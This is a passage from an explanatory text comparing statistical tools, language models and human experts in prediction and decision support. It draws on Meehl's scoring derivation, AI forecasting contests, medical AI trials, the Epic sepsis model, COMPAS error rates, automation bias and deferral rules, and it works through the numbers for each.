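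Recht's derivation avoids this dispute because it requires only agreement on how to score predictions. Suppose a forecaster assigns each of N people a prediction p between 0 and 1. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A scoring function S(p, y), chosen in advance, gives the penalty for each prediction, and the forecaster with the lowest average penalty wins.

Now sort the people into groups with identical recorded facts. Everyone in a group has to get the same prediction, because the forecaster has nothing else to go on. If a group has n members and the event happens to a share q of them, the group adds this much to the average penalty:

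(n/N) × [q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0)]

Nothing about any individual remains in this expression except the outcome rate of the group. The best value of p therefore depends only on q and on the scoring function. For the squared-error score, known as the Brier score, the penalty is (p − y)², and the part in square brackets becomes

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the second term. The first term is zero when p equals q, so the best prediction for each person is the outcome rate among people with the same recorded facts.

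As an example, take 20 defendants with identical court records, six of whom will miss their hearing. The outcome rate is 0.3.

| Predictions for the 20 defendants | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0.3 for everyone | 0.210 |
| 0.1 for ten people and 0.5 for the other ten, when three in each ten miss court | 0.250 |
| 1 for a man who is in hospital and does miss court, 0.3 for the rest | 0.186 |
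| The same, but also 1 for a woman who then appears | 0.231 |

The second row shows an expert who sees differences between people that are unrelated to whether they turn up. The third row shows an expert who beats the outcome rate. The derivation allows this because the expert knows a fact missing from the record. If the court's clerks recorded hospital stays, the formula would put the man in a group of his own and predict 5/19 for everyone else, and its error would fall to 0.184.

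### Broken legs

Meehl gave a famous example of the third row. A table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance of a cinema trip near zero, while the table still gives 90% because it doesn't record injuries. A *broken-leg case* is one in which the tool's data lack a decisive fact.

Meehl accepted that experts can notice such facts, but he wanted someone to count their exceptions and check how often they turn out to be right. The last row of the table shows why. One correct exception reduced the total error, and one mistaken exception more than cancelled the gain. With these numbers, an expert who declares certain people sure to miss court has to be right about 65% of the time to break even with the flat prediction of 0.3, and feeling surer than usual does not show that the expert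 is right that often.

Robyn Dawes tried a similar test on the committee that chose psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. A formula based on earlier decisions could have eliminated 55% of the applicants whom the committee considered and later rejected, without eliminating anyone it accepted. Before adopting the formula, Dawes told his colleagues that they would see only applicants who had passed this screen. He then secretly included some who had failed it but had a particular strength that grades and test scores did not show. None of his colleagues noticed, and none rated these applicants highly enough to give them a chance of admission. For every applicant with a special strength who failed the screen, another with a comparable strength had passed it.

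The experiment shows that, in a competition for places, exceptions can be less unusual than they look. But it judged applicants by the committee's own approval, not by success in graduate school, so a talent the committee undervalued would have failed this test too. The argument also does not carry over well to bail or hospital treatment, where a man in hospital should not lose out because somebody else also has a good excuse.

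### The conditions behind the result

The derivation does not fully support Recht's description of statistical rules as more accurate than clinical intuition "almost by definition". It shows that the ideal prediction is an outcome rate, but nobody knows that rate until the outcomes are in. The tool's builder has to estimate it from earlier cases, and nine yes-or-no facts already divide those into 512 groups, many of them nearly empty. A formula can be less accurate than a good expert if its facts are uninformative, if it uses too many facts for its data, or if gaps in the records are handled badly. The reviews by Grove and Ægisdóttir were needed to show that this rarely happened in practice.

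The result depends on four conditions. The question must have a small set of possible answers. A machine must be able to read the relevant facts. Future cases must involve people who resemble those in the records. And everyone must agree to judge predictors by their average accuracy.

The last condition is a choice of values that an agency has to make itself, however much the technology improves. In an average, small gains for many people can offset one person's avoidable loss. The average also depends on a scoring function, which reflects somebody's judgement of how bad each kind of mistake is. Meehl never wanted to abolish clinicians, and thought them indispensable for open-ended questions.

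Advances in AI have considerably weakened the first two conditions. When Meehl looked back on his book in 1986, computers could barely read printed characters. A current language model can take in a full set of medical notes, a transcript of a hearing or a photograph, so it can use more of the information an expert has. The notes already contain many of the exceptional facts that Meehl illustrated with the broken leg. The model can also propose any diagnosis instead of choosing from a short list. But the test then needs human judgement again, because someone must decide whether "viral chest infection" is close enough to "influenza pneumonia" to count as correct.

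### AI forecasters

Forecasting contests test AI systems on questions whose outcomes are not yet known, so the systems cannot have memorised them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from the prediction platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

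The average does not show how much the AI systems differed. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual system, and a team of all 274 systems scored about 12 points per question below the professionals. An agency that bought one of these systems could not count on professional-level forecasts.

Other results are similar. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that these systems use general language models to read the news and weigh data, much as a human forecaster does. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on a separate set of questions. Superforecasters are people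 with an exceptional record in such contests.

Good Judgment, a company that sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, disputes how much this proves. Its *Not So Fast* argues that many of the questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be settled from databases and are unlike the novel situations that clients ask about. It adds that the AI systems may partly be repeating prices from betting markets. The company has an obvious interest, but both points bear on decisions about people. There is no betting market on whether a particular defendant will come to court, and most benefit claims get no newspaper coverage.

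Meehl's problem also involves conditional predictions, a difference from the contests that Good Judgment does not mention. A parole board, for example, needs to know what a prisoner will do *if* it releases him. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions about a year earlier. Researchers in the field expected steady improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters on these questions. The contests are therefore strong evidence that AI can weigh mixed written evidence as well as professionals do, but weaker evidence that it can predict the effects of a decision.

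### Examination questions and real patients

Language models first attracted attention in medicine by passing licensing examinations. An examination question supplies the relevant facts, leaves out most of the irrelevant ones and guarantees that one of the listed answers is correct. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Suhana Bedi and colleagues removed that guarantee by replacing the correct option in 68 questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. Accuracy fell for all six models they tested, by about 9 to 38 percentage points. The models built to reason at length before answering lost the least, and later ones may lose less still. Even so, some of the earlier examination scores clearly came from recognising a familiar answer.

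In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft made the task more realistic by turning 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that begin with a few lines about the patient. The doctor or AI system then has to ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis. Microsoft's best system solved 85.5% of the cases, while 21 practising physicians averaged 20%.

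That gap is partly due to the rules. The physicians could not look anything up or consult a colleague, and most doctors would do both in such a case. The journal also picks its cases because they are rare or puzzling. They include no one with a simple cold, so the exercise cannot show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a serious disease in a healthy person.

Ordinary patients provide a better test. In *Superhuman Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician*, Peter Brodeur and colleagues drew fewer than 80 cases at random from a Boston hospital's emergency department. They gave the written records to OpenAI's o1 model and to two experienced physicians. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing who had produced them. With only the information available when the patient arrived, o1 gave the right diagnosis or something very close in about two-thirds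 of cases, compared with about half for the two physicians. The gap narrowed as more test results came in.

This comparison meets Meehl's rule about equal information, but only by keeping the physicians away from the patients. The nurses and doctors who wrote the records had already decided what to ask, which complaints to take seriously and what to write down. The sample was also small and came from a single hospital. The results may understate what current models can do, because o1 dates from 2024 and much stronger models have since replaced it. It would be unwise to justify keeping doctors by claiming that they diagnose better from a written file. There is a much stronger case for keeping them to examine patients and create the file, although these studies did not test that role.

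### The base-rate sum

A tool that performs well on average can still perform badly in the place that buys it. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people for a condition that affects 2% of them. The tool detects 80% of those affected and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Affected | Not affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| No alert | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

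Only 160 of the 1,140 alerts, or 14%, are correct. The tool classifies 89.8% of people correctly overall, but a tool that never raised an alert would classify about 98% correctly.

If a specialist clinic uses the same tool on 10,000 patients of whom 20% have the condition, the tool gives 1,600 true alerts and 800 false ones, so two-thirds of its alerts are correct. A supplier who tests a product in such a clinic can honestly report a share of correct alerts that a general hospital will not achieve. For half the alerts in the general hospital to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 10% to about 1.6%.

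### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, offered hospitals a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone outside the company had published a large test of it.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model in 2021, covering 38,455 hospital stays, of which 7% involved sepsis. Their main measure was the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported values from 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, and missed the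 other 1,709 sepsis cases.

The study also allowed a rough comparison with unaided doctors. Only 183 of the correct alerts were for patients whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time. Staff had treated the rest promptly without needing the model.

How much better the company's figures look depends largely on the cut-off time for counting predictions. The first version of the model used orders for antibiotics among its cues, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already. A model can therefore score well by relying on signs of the doctor's own suspicion. A later Michigan study, by Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024), looked only at predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, and found the model little or no better than chance. A test that gives the model and the doctor equal information must compare them at the same moment.

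Epic revised the model in 2022. It changed the definition of when sepsis begins, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. These changes address the faults that the Michigan team found. But hospitals may now be running differently trained versions, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence about how the model performs at another. Each hospital needs to test its version on its own later patients, using predictions made before treatment began.

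### Drift

Even a tool that passes such a test will not stay accurate indefinitely, because populations, treatments and record-keeping change while the formula keeps applying the old outcome rates. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, whereas medical risk scores can go unchanged for decades even though they stop being useful within years.

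Wong and colleagues counted the alerts from Epic's model in 24 American hospitals as the first wave of Covid-19 arrived in the spring of 2020. The number of patients fell by 35% because the hospitals had postponed routine care, but the number of alerts rose by 43%. Some of the extra alerts were probably justified, as Covid-19 can itself cause sepsis. But staff had to deal with more than twice as many alerts per patient at an already difficult time, and the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off.

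Experts also learn from past cases, which may stop being a good guide. In March 2020 a doctor, unlike the model, could hear that a new virus had arrived and distrust old habits. A language model with access to current news can do some of this too, but its results may change because the supplier replaces the model, even if the patients stay the same. An agency can rerun a fixed set of past cases with known outcomes after each update, but it also needs recent cases to detect changes in the people it serves.

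### Different error rates for different groups

A single accuracy figure can also hide that a tool makes more mistakes about some people than others. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend over the next two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium- or high-risk score. The tool's maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

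Both statements can be true. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of the people a tool rates as high risk reoffend, and 20% of those it rates as low risk do. Suppose also that the tool rates 500 of the 1,000 people in group A as high risk, but 200 of the 1,000 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 400 | 280 |
| Do not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| Rated high risk but do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
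| False-alarm rate among those who do not reoffend | 33% | 11% |

A person in group A who would not reoffend is three times as likely to get the high-risk label as such a person in group B, even though the label is equally reliable for both groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that if two groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, a high-risk label cannot be equally reliable for both groups while the tool also has the same rates of false alarms and missed cases for both.

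More accurate predictions make the conflict smaller, but only perfect ones would remove it. Part of the difference in reoffending rates may also come from the police, since courts usually record new arrests and officers do not patrol every neighbourhood equally. The same conflict applies to judges who work without a tool, and their false-alarm rates can be just as uneven. A court comparing judges with the tool should calculate these figures for both, and it has to decide which kind of equality matters more before it can say which treats defendants more fairly.

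## Presenting the advice and testing whether people decide better with it

A court that knows all its tool's error rates still does not know whether its judges will decide better when they see the scores. They may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) likewise points out that a medical model's accuracy does not establish that doctors reason more accurately when they use it. The effect on decisions depends partly on how the tool presents its advice, and the only way to measure it is to compare people's decisions with and without the tool.

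### Four ways to present help

The simplest way to present the advice is to show it first, so that a doctor opening a file sees "probably pneumonia" before reading anything else. This is quick, and it helps most when the doctor would otherwise have no good idea of the diagnosis. The risk is anchoring, which means giving too little weight to evidence against a first impression.

Alternatively, the doctor can commit to a diagnosis before seeing the tool's. The two opinions are then independent, so agreement between them is some evidence that they are right, and disagreement shows where to look again. The hospital also gets a record of its doctors' unaided diagnoses. But this takes longer, and people may defend an answer once they have written it down.

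Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial with 70 American doctors to compare seeing an AI's analysis before and after committing to a diagnosis. Each doctor worked through up to six written cases, and graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors who first saw the analysis, from a customised version of GPT-4, averaged 85%. Those who committed first averaged 75% before seeing it and 82% after. The overall difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance, though doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The trial gives no reason to think that committing first makes doctors more accurate. But GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as either group, so an independent opinion could rarely have protected a doctor from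 bad advice.

The transcripts also showed a problem with the second order. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but its analysis still seemed to lean towards them. A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. To prevent this, the software can run the model on the case file alone and store the result before giving the model the doctor's answers.

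A third kind of tool criticises the person's own plan. Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who sees patients on her own, much as a nurse practitioner does. Listening to an infant's chest, she heard a whoosh that can indicate a heart defect. She says she would have missed it on any other day, and credits AI Consult, a program that double-checks her work. A specialist confirmed the defect.

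*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, which runs the clinics, designed the program. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record, the program sends the clinician's notes to a language model. A green mark means no concern, a yellow bell marks a comment the clinician can ignore, and a red alert blocks the screen until the clinician has read it. An earlier version gave advice only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits.

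The check was difficult to time. When Penda tried running it as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, the clinician had often already explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward. If the check ran too early, the notes contained too little to criticise. The advantage of this approach is that clinicians still think through every case, and the tool interrupts only when something looks wrong. However, the tool has only the written record, so it can point out a missing temperature but not a rash that the clinician saw and didn't record.

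The last approach is to provide evidence without a conclusion. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, argue that most "decision support" gives doctors ready-made conclusions that compete with their own judgement. They give the example of two patients, one recovering and one getting worse, whose measurements match at one moment. A model that uses only those measurements gives both the same prediction, although one may be ready to go home and the other may soon need intensive care. A chart of each patient's last three days would show the difference.

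This keeps the reasoning with the doctor, but it is slower and helps little if the doctor cannot interpret the chart. The builder still influences the decision by choosing what to display. Sokol and colleagues argue for this approach but do not report a trial of it, and there is much less experimental evidence for it than for giving verdicts.

### Better than the person, worse than the tool

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a small correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means one group's average was half a standard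 deviation higher than the other's.

On average, people working with AI performed better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Judged only by performance, it would have been better on average to use just the stronger of the two.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate this. They used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was equally accurate in both.

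| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. We can estimate how demanding that judgement is by assuming that the person's and the AI's mistakes are unrelated, and that people keep any answer on which both agree. For the hotel reviews, only the AI is right in about 33% of cases and only the person in about 15%, so choosing between them affects accuracy only in these 48%. Always siding with the AI would be correct in 69% of them (33 ÷ 48), but the participants' result implies that they chose correctly in only about 60%. For the birds, the same calculation implies that participants chose correctly in about 86% of such cases, compared with 61% if they had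 always trusted themselves.

The more accurate a tool is, the harder it is for a person using it to match its accuracy. If the tool is right in 95% of cases and the person in 80%, the person has to pick the right answer in 83% of the cases where only one of them is right to do as well as the tool alone. A better tool can therefore improve assisted decisions and still leave them further behind what the tool would achieve alone.

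Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, which produces text or images. They drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35).

The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most researchers never measured the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the human authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Some individual figures may therefore be wrong, though random errors are unlikely to produce the same pattern twice.

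Dividing the work between people and AI may be more promising than having both answer the whole question. In the 2026 review, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their positive average effect could have been due to chance. Neither review shows that dividing the work caused the improvement, because experimenters who divided it may also have chosen more suitable tasks.

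### Scores for judges and admissions officers

Laboratory volunteers have little at stake and often little expertise, but Dane County, Wisconsin, allowed researchers to test the PSA with judges making real bail decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. Court staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them if the case number ended in an even digit, and no printout if it ended in an odd one. Nobody outside the clerk's office knew the next number, so prosecutors could not steer cases into either group.

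In the first 1,891 cases, the printout made almost no difference to the type of bail. The judge released defendants on a signature in 705 of 943 cases without the printout and 705 of 948 with it. Defendants' later behaviour also barely differed overall.

Similar totals could still hide better choices about whom to release. Ben-Michael and colleagues checked this by counting two kinds of error: releasing someone on a signature who then misbehaved, and demanding cash from someone who would have behaved without it. The selective labels problem hides the second kind in any single case. Random assignment makes it possible to compare the two groups all the same. Let h be the share of defendants who would behave if released on a signature. Then

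share given needless cash bail = h − share released on a signature who behaved

Apart from chance, h is the same for odd and even case numbers, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's figure from the other's. What remains appears in the court's records.

The printout did not significantly reduce either kind of error, and the estimates were fairly precise. The best rule the researchers found was to show the score only for defendants with high scores on all three risks, which would have reduced errors about new crimes by only about one percentage point. These are interim results from one county. The tool was also less accurate than the judge, so the results do not show how judges would respond to a more accurate one.

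Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude from a wider review that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Judges often overrode them, and in Virginia the scores' influence on sentences declined over time. The legal force of a recommendation may matter more than the score's accuracy. Kentucky's judges did become more lenient when the state recommended leniency, but that recommendation was a legal default, whereas a Dane County judge could disregard the printout.

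Admissions officers also seem hard to sway. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. The university's tool was an imitative algorithm that used past decisions to predict how likely each applicant was to get in. It showed officers this prediction as a score from 1 to 10, intended to help them decide which files to read first.

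The researchers trained two versions of the scoring algorithm on slightly different years of data. The versions were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. By randomly choosing which score the officers saw, the researchers could measure the effect of a higher score without deliberately giving anyone a worse one.

When the two scores differed, applicants shown with the higher one were admitted 0.42 percentage points more often, a difference that could well be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a small decrease to an increase of about 1.1 points. A moderate effect is still possible, because only about 4% of these applicants got in and the upper end would mean a quarter more admissions. The scores usually differed by only one or two steps, and officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read. Every officer saw some score, so the experiment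 cannot show whether having a score is better than having none. It also cannot show whether the officers chose well, since a university has no agreed measure of a correct admission.

### Language models with doctors

Doctors can gain little from a model that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Everett and colleagues designed their trial in response because they thought the physicians had not known how to question the model. Their software presented its analysis in a fixed format, and the gains of seven to ten points suggest that the format helped.

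Written cases cannot show what happens to patients. Penda Health's clinics offer the best evidence on that, from two studies of AI Consult.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model. Independent physicians looked for errors in the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That amounts to avoiding a diagnostic error in about one of every 18 visits and a treatment error in about one of every 14. The effect was larger after Penda began actively encouraging its staff to use the tool. But the physicians were grading written notes, and a tool that comments on notes may improve the notes more than the care. When the clinics called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling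 better, compared with 4.3% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was whether a patient's treatment failed within 14 days, as judged by experts.

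| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the main analysis | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the researchers estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. The notes did improve, with reviewers considerably more likely to agree that the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan were appropriate. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost about 4 cents.

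Better plans might not have produced visibly healthier patients for several reasons. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, which leaves little room for improvement in two weeks. Penda already audited its clinicians, so the tool may help more in clinics with weaker supervision. The tool also used GPT-4o, and much stronger models now exist. But a stronger model would not remove the other two limits, and clinicians often did not follow even GPT-4o's good advice.

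### Following wrong advice and rejecting good advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss problems it does not flag. People also agree with good advice, so a high rate of agreement with a tool does not prove automation bias. To test for it, researchers show some participants deliberately wrong advice and compare them with people who see the same cases without advice. If 20% of unaided doctors make a certain mistake and 50% make it after the tool suggests it, the advice raised the error rate by 30 percentage points.

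Thomas Dratsch and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2023. They showed radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, and made some of the suggestions wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience did much worse on the images with wrong suggestions, though the most experienced were misled least. A hospital therefore can't rely on its senior staff to catch all of the tool's mistakes.

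Studies outside medicine give mixed results. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which human monitors were less likely to step in when a recommendation was among the least accurate. They also cite a study of an American child-protection hotline where the tool had sometimes displayed incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones, even though overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family to check the score against, which a reviewer who sees only the tool's output lacks.

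The opposite failure is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a tool's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even though it is still more accurate than the alternative. In experiments from 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and to choose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform them. They seemed to forgive their own mistakes more easily than the model's. The researchers later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

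People do not always distrust algorithms at first. Other experiments have found that laypeople give more weight to identical advice if they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. The same staff may therefore trust a new tool too much in its first month and too little after a conspicuous mistake. Encouraging them to trust it more in general would reduce the second error but worsen the first, so they need to learn which cases the tool gets wrong.

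Explaining the advice doesn't seem to teach people much unless they also find out whether it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical experiment had one session, about 30 cases and no practice, and participants were told the correct answers in only 10 of the papers.

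| AI explained its advice, and participants | Combination compared with the better party alone (g) |
|---|---|
| did not learn the correct answers | −0.31 |
| learned the correct answers | 0.30 |

The positive figure is uncertain, and the true value could be zero. None of these experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap. It is still plausible that feedback matters, because people who never learn the outcome cannot tell a sound explanation from one that merely reads well.

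Many officials do not find out whether their decisions were right. Judges, for example, never learn whether the defendants they jailed would have come to court. An agency can partly make up for this by giving staff past cases with known outcomes to practise on, including some in which the tool was wrong.

### Warnings that people stop reading

When advice comes as warnings, staff who receive too many false ones stop reading them. This is called *alert fatigue*. At the University of Michigan, Epic's sepsis model raised 38 alerts for each patient who might have benefited from one. If every alert took two minutes to check, staff would spend more than an hour checking alerts to find each such patient. A nurse can then reasonably ignore a particular alert to save time, but a nurse who ignores them all will miss the patients who needed help.

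Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real cases, so choosing it means deciding how much staff time to spend on false alarms to catch one more real case. Penda's staff faced this choice with AI Consult. In early tests, red alerts kept appearing because clinicians had not recorded a full medical history. The alerts were medically reasonable, but satisfying them would have required busy clinics to change how they wrote notes, so Penda relaxed that standard. It kept the red alert for missing vital signs such as temperature, because so many later decisions depend on them. A programming fault also meant that dismissing one red alert triggered another check, which sometimes produced a chain of pop-ups.

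People may not act on an alert even when it is accurate. In the randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinicians' response was justified in 28.4% of cases.

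Fatigue from false alarms is unlikely to explain this, because few of the red alerts were wrong. Some clinicians may have already told the patient the plan, a problem Penda had met during development. Others may have known something that was in neither the notes nor the experts' file, such as what the patient could afford. A supplier's figure for the accuracy of its alerts therefore doesn't show what staff do after reading them, which has to be counted separately.

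### Losing skill

Even a tool that improves decisions now could leave people less able to manage without it. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at several Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients in the later examinations.

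We would expect this if the doctors had come to rely on the marks. But the study was observational, and the patients, the workload or the choice of which examinations to do without AI may have changed at the same time. Because the researchers did not randomly assign some doctors to keep working without the tool, the result does not prove that AI reduced the doctors' skill, though it is a good reason to measure it.

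A randomised experiment with high-school students in Turkey strengthens this concern. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. The students solved more practice problems, but those who used an ordinary chat version did worse than other students in a later examination without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of full answers largely avoided this harm. The comparison suggests that the form of the help matters, and that criticism and evidence are better than ready-made verdicts, although students learning something new differ from experienced doctors.

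At Penda, the share of visits in the AI group that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the earlier study. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned from the tool. They may have become better clinicians or learned to write notes that did not trigger red alerts. To find out which, Penda could have switched the tool off for randomly chosen clinicians after several months and compared their work with that of colleagues who had never used it. A hospital could do the same for a few days each year, which would also show whether staff could cope if the system failed.

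### What a buyer should demand

An agency that buys a decision-support tool should ask for a trial that compares decisions on similar cases made by people alone, by the tool alone, and by people using the tool. Without results for the tool alone, a supplier can truthfully report an improvement even if staff are losing most of the tool's advantage. The trial also needs to include people using the tool, because comparing people alone with the tool alone can show that the tool predicts well, but not that anyone will decide better with it.

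One trial can provide all three. Dane County's staff calculated the PSA for every defendant but showed it to the judge in only half the cases. The hidden scores still showed what the tool would have recommended, so the trial didn't need to let the tool set anyone's bail. Where labels are selective, as in bail, this design gives a range for the tool's error rate instead of an exact figure. The range can still be narrow enough to settle the question. In Dane County, it showed that the tool alone would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did.

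If the same official can work with and without the tool, the agency should randomly choose which cases get it. If officials would apply what they learn from the tool to cases without it, as Penda's clinicians might have, the agency should randomly choose which officials get it instead. Whoever judges the results must not know which decisions had help, and the judge should not be a model similar to the tool. In the earlier Penda study, GPT-4.1's grading of the visits showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while the physicians' grading showed 13%.

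The trial also has to track what happens to the people affected, because better paperwork may not improve health or prevent needless jailings. This can be expensive. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients. A single clinic cannot run a trial that large, but a health ministry or a group of hospitals can. If nobody can afford one, the supplier should claim only what its own trial measured.

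The contract should specify what happens when the supplier replaces the model. A small repeat trial can check whether staff still respond to the advice as they did before. If the tool alone is more accurate than staff using it, the agency should work out how many extra mistakes staff involvement causes, because anyone who wants to keep staff in the decision for other reasons will have to justify those mistakes.

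## Deciding which cases a person must take and making the review real

If a tool makes fewer mistakes alone than staff make with its help, an agency can still pass some cases to a person and let the tool decide the rest. This is called *deferral*. The agency then needs a rule for choosing which cases go to a person, and a reviewer who examines them properly.

### The sum behind deferral

The usual rule compares two expected costs. The tool should keep a case when

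tool's chance of error × cost of an error < person's chance of error × cost of an error + cost of the review

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 100, a review by a person counts as a loss of 3, and the person errs in 5% of cases. Sending a case to the person then has an average loss of 5 + 3 = 8. If the tool gives its answer a 90% chance of being right, leaving the case to the tool has an average loss of 10, so the person should take it. At 97%, the average loss is 3, so the tool should keep the case. The two options have the same average loss at 92%.

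C. K. Chow worked out an early version of this rule for machines that read printed characters, so that they could reject smudged ones. A more recent approach, *learning to defer*, trains a model's predictions together with its choice of which cases to hand to a person. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the formal version of this approach to Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. A model trained this way can concentrate on the cases that people find hard.

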